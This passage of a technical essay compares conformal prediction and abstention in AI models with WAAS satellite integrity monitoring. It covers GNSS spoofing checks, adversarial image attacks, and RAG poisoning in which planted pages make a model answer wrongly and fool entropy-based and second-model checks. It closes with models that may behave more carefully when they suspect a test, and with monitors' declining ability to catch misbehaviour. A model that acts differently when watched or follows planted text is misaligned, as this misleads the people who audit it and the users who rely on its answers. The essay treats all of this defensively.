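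w(x) = frequency of x among new cases / frequency of x among calibration cases

The threshold is then the score at or below which the cases carry a share 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new case's weight, and the method sets that case's score to infinity as a precaution.

Suppose a sign classifier is calibrated on 900 photographs taken by day and 100 taken at night. Its prediction sets omit the correct label for 5% of the daytime signs and 55% of the night-time ones, which averages to the 10% target. If half of the new photographs are taken at night, the average miss rate rises to 30%. Weighting each daytime calibration photograph by 0.56 and each night-time one by 5 raises the threshold enough to bring the average back to 10%. But the 100 night-time photographs then carry half the total weight, so the 1,000 weighted photographs give only about as much statistical precision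 as 360 unweighted ones.

Weighting would not have been enough in October 2003 because the relationship between the inputs and the error had changed. A satellite at the same elevation and time of day had a different error distribution from the day before. Engineers could add the level of disturbance as an input, but this would help only if the calibration data included storms that severe, since weighting cannot make up for missing cases.

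A second method, from Barber, Candès and colleagues' *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2023), allows the relationship to change too. The user fixes the weights in advance, usually giving more to recent cases. If the cases are independent, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ

where w̃ᵢ is the normalized weight of calibration case i. The distance dᵢ is the largest difference between the probabilities that any event has under the old case's distribution and under the new one's. If nothing has changed, every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee returns.

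Suppose the probability of any event shifts by at most 1 in 10,000 from one case to the next. If the user gives equal weight to the last 1,000 cases, coverage could fall up to 10 percentage points short of its target. Using only the last 100 cases reduces the possible shortfall to 1 point, but coverage then varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Under this bound, a very strict target leaves little room for drift. A shortfall of 1 in 10,000 is negligible compared with a 10% miss rate, but it is a thousand times the WAAS limit of one failure in ten million.

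### Learning from each miss

In practice, nobody knows the distances dᵢ. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, avoids them by adjusting the target after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the miss rate the user wants, αₜ is the setting used for case t, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. With α at 10% and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which makes the next set larger. A success raises αₜ by 0.001, so nine successes cancel one miss.

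The proof needs no assumption about the data. If αₜ falls to zero or below, the method outputs every possible answer and can't miss. If αₜ reaches 1, the method outputs an empty set and must miss. These two limits keep αₜ between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(Tα − number of misses), with t = T.

The left side can never be much larger than 1, so the number of misses stays within about 1/γ of Tα. If γ is 0.01, that margin is 100 misses, so the miss rate is within about 10 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and 0.1 points after 100,000, even if an adversary chooses the data.

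This guarantee covers only the long-run average. A method that output every possible answer nine times in ten and an empty set the tenth time would also have a miss rate of 10%. When conditions change suddenly, the misses cluster. In the example, a method starting at αₜ = 10% could miss twelve times in a row before it began to output every possible answer. Larger sets later would bring the average back down, but they wouldn't help anyone who had relied on those twelve sets.

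Adaptive conformal inference becomes unusable at aviation's target miss rate, α, of one in ten million. A single miss pushes αₜ below zero, and each later success restores only a ten-millionth of that drop. The system would have to abstain for about ten million cases, or nearly four months at one case per second. It also cannot react until a prediction set has missed the true answer. WAAS can enlarge its bounds as soon as the measurements stop fitting a plane, which may be before any aircraft's error exceeds its protection level.

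### Surveyed stations and audited questions

The update rule also needs quick feedback on whether each set contained the right answer. A surveyed reference station supplies this feedback every second. The station also tracks many of the same satellites as nearby aircraft, through much of the same atmosphere. Even so, engineers check the station data before using them to build the threat model. Each station has three receivers, and *WAAS and the Ionosphere* describes a voting scheme that keeps a measurement of the ionosphere only if the receivers agree within a fixed tolerance.

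The closest equivalent for a language model is an audit, in which people grade a sample of its answers. Audits are slow. If an error rate doubles from 2% to 4% and staff grade 50 answers a day, a test with a false-alarm rate of one in twenty would need about 450 graded answers, or nine days of grading, for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Some answers also take a long time to grade. A wrong diagnosis may not come to light for months, and meanwhile the threshold would reflect conditions that no longer exist.

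An audited question also reveals less about similar questions than a reference station does about nearby receivers. A faulty satellite clock affects every station that tracks the satellite, so a few stations can protect a continent. A model's mistake about a newly approved drug may not affect its answers about anything else, and an audit that includes no questions about that drug will miss it.

### False signals that agree

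In spoofing, someone transmits false navigation signals that a receiver mistakes for real ones. If the false ranges all fit one wrong position, the residuals are as small as they would be for the right position, so RAIM detects no fault. The fault probabilities in the protection level equation don't help either, because they describe chance failures, which rarely affect several satellites together, while an attacker can falsify all of the signals at once.

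Spoofing is now a regular problem for airlines. A working group organized by OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. The 2026 Inside GNSS column *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* points to websites that use the positions aircraft broadcast to map interference within a day or two.

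One defence is authentication, in which the operator attaches a cryptographic code to the satellite's message and the receiver checks that only the operator could have produced it. Europe's Galileo has offered this on its open service since July 2025. Authentication establishes who wrote the message, but not that the contents are right or that the signal arrived without added delay. A genuine satellite with a failing clock would pass the check, so receivers still need integrity monitoring.

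Augmentation messages, such as those from WAAS, also need protection. They contain both the corrections and the error bounds, and certified receivers trust them completely, so a false message could move the computed position and shrink the protection level at the same time. In *Limiting the Potential Impact of SBAS Spoofing* (2026), Walter, Wang and Blanch calculate that the resulting error could reach 32 kilometres for today's single-frequency service. The message format allows such large corrections because it dates from when the US government deliberately degraded GPS. Authentication for these messages is still several years away, so the paper proposes two simpler checks for the meantime.

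The first check compares the corrections with what the GPS operator has promised. For satellite j, with a clock and orbit correction Δyⱼ, the receiver tests whether

|Δyⱼ − median(Δy)| > 4.42 √(σ²_URA + σ²_UDRE)

where σ_URA describes the satellite's own expected error and σ_UDRE the expected error of the correction. Subtracting the median removes any clock offset common to all satellites. The operator puts the probability of a fault affecting several GPS satellites at no more than one in 100 million, and in data from 2008 to 2025 no two had large errors at the same time. If two or more corrections fail the test, the receiver should therefore stop using that source. If only one fails and is also larger than 30 metres, the receiver drops that satellite.

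False alarms should be rare. On a typical day, the second-largest WAAS correction was less than 1.3 times its expected error, while the threshold is 4.42 times. Inside GNSS suggests that manufacturers could use a much smaller multiplier to catch smaller false corrections.

The check limits the damage but doesn't make the position safe for landing. In the single-frequency service, a false message could still cause an error of roughly 300 to 1,500 metres, compared with a horizontal alert limit of 40 metres. The check also doesn't cover ionospheric corrections.

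The second check compares two positions, one calculated with the augmentation message and the other with RAIM or ARAIM. If both bounds hold, the positions can't be further apart than the sum of their protection levels. If the protection levels are 20 metres for the first position and 60 metres for the second, for example, a gap of more than 80 metres means that at least one bound has failed. A false first position that passed could still be up to 140 metres from the true one, since the second position may be off by 60 metres. This check is tighter than the first, but the receiver has to compute two positions. Both checks assume that the satellite signals themselves are genuine.

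### Attacks on a model's confidence

Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier give a wrong label with high confidence. Such images are not exchangeable with ordinary calibration images, so the conformal coverage guarantee no longer holds. The consistency test for runway corners offers some protection, because an attacker would have to move the estimated corners together so that they still fit a runway.

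Language models that read web pages or documents face a similar threat from planted text. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reported that adding five false passages per question to a database of millions led models to give the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Planted text can also defeat the checks meant to catch errors. Suppose a model's ten sampled answers normally split six to four, giving a semantic entropy of 0.67, and the system abstains. If a false page leads the model to give the same wrong answer all ten times, the entropy drops to zero and the system answers. A second model used to check the answer may make the same mistake if it reads the same page.

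An attacker can also make a system abstain when it should answer, for instance by planting contradictory pages. This resembles jamming, which blocks satellite signals instead of imitating them, so users lose the service but are not misled.

### Prediction sets that allow for an attack

Robust conformal methods restore coverage by assuming a limit on what the attacker can do. If an attack can change any answer's score by at most M, the method raises the threshold by M. A set that would have contained the right answer without the attack will then still contain it.

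In the earlier traffic sign example, if an attack could change scores by up to 0.10, the threshold would rise from 0.83 to 0.93. The set would then contain every sign with a probability of at least 7%, instead of 17%. The set for the blurred photograph would grow from two speed limits to three.

For a neural network, finding a valid M is difficult. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) average the score over many copies of the image with random noise added. This limits how much the score can change if the attacker's total change to the pixels stays below a stated size. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) later showed that the guarantee was flawed in practice. When they corrected it, the original method's sets contained every possible label on three standard image collections. Their improved version made the sets up to 17 times smaller on ImageNet, which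 still leaves about 60 of the 1,000 possible labels in a set.

Attackers may also tamper with the calibration data. Changing m scores can move the threshold by at most m ranks, so a designer who expects up to 10 altered cases out of 1,000 can use the 911th smallest score instead of the 901st. A target of one in ten million requires at least 9,999,999 cases, and with that minimum the threshold is already the largest score, so allowing for even one altered case would make it infinite.

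Text has no natural equivalent of a small change to the pixels, because one added sentence can reverse an answer. A designer can instead assume a limit on the number of planted documents. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposes that the system answer from each document separately and take a vote. Suppose at most two of ten documents are planted. A vote of eight to two is then safe, because replacing two planted votes for the majority with honest votes for the other side would still leave a result of six to four. A vote of seven to three could have been five to five without the attack, so the system should abstain. However, the assumed limit of two may be wrong, and honest documents can repeat the same mistake.

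### A new model needs a new threshold

A calibrated threshold applies to one version of a model. When the developer updates the model, the same score may correspond to a different error rate, even if the new version is better overall.

Suppose an old model would get 250 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all. With its confidence threshold, it answers 600 and gets 30 wrong, an error rate of 5%. Its replacement would get only 120 of the 1,000 wrong, but it reports higher confidence on nearly everything. With the old threshold, it answers 900 and gets 90 wrong, so the error rate among its answers doubles to 10%. Huang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models gave far more confident wrong answers than their base versions, which shows that training can change confidence this much.

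Changes to the prompt, the search index or the randomness of sampling can have the same effect. A company that uses a model through an online service therefore needs a fixed version, or at least notice of any change. It can reuse its calibration questions for the new version, but somebody has to grade the new answers. If the questions are in the new version's training data, the company needs new ones.

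WAAS engineers also have to redo their calculations when something changes, though much less often. *WAAS and the Ionosphere* reports six updates to the threat model over the system's lifetime. In one case, adding a GPS satellite triggered a minor software error that left out data from six dates. The engineers recomputed those data, which slightly changed the errors behind the threat model, and used the corrected data in the next version.

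### Models that suspect a test

A language model may behave differently if it infers from a question that someone is testing it, whereas a satellite transmits the same signal whether a surveyed station or an aircraft receives it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, partly to see how easily a monitor, often another AI model, could catch them misbehaving. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will always behave as intended, and cites recent incidents in which they did not, including one during AISI's own testing. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

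This work concerns whether models behave as intended and whether monitors can catch them when they don't, not whether a model knows when to decline a factual question. The effect of test awareness on calibrated abstention appears to be unmeasured, and a model that suspects it is being tested may answer no differently.

More calibration data would not reveal whether a model is more careful when it suspects a test. Suppose such a model gets 4% of its answers wrong in audits but 8% in ordinary use. An audit with a million test questions would measure the 4% precisely but miss the 8%. A safer approach is to grade a random sample of answers the model has already given to real users, with their consent. The model cannot single out the audited questions, because they are chosen after it has answered.
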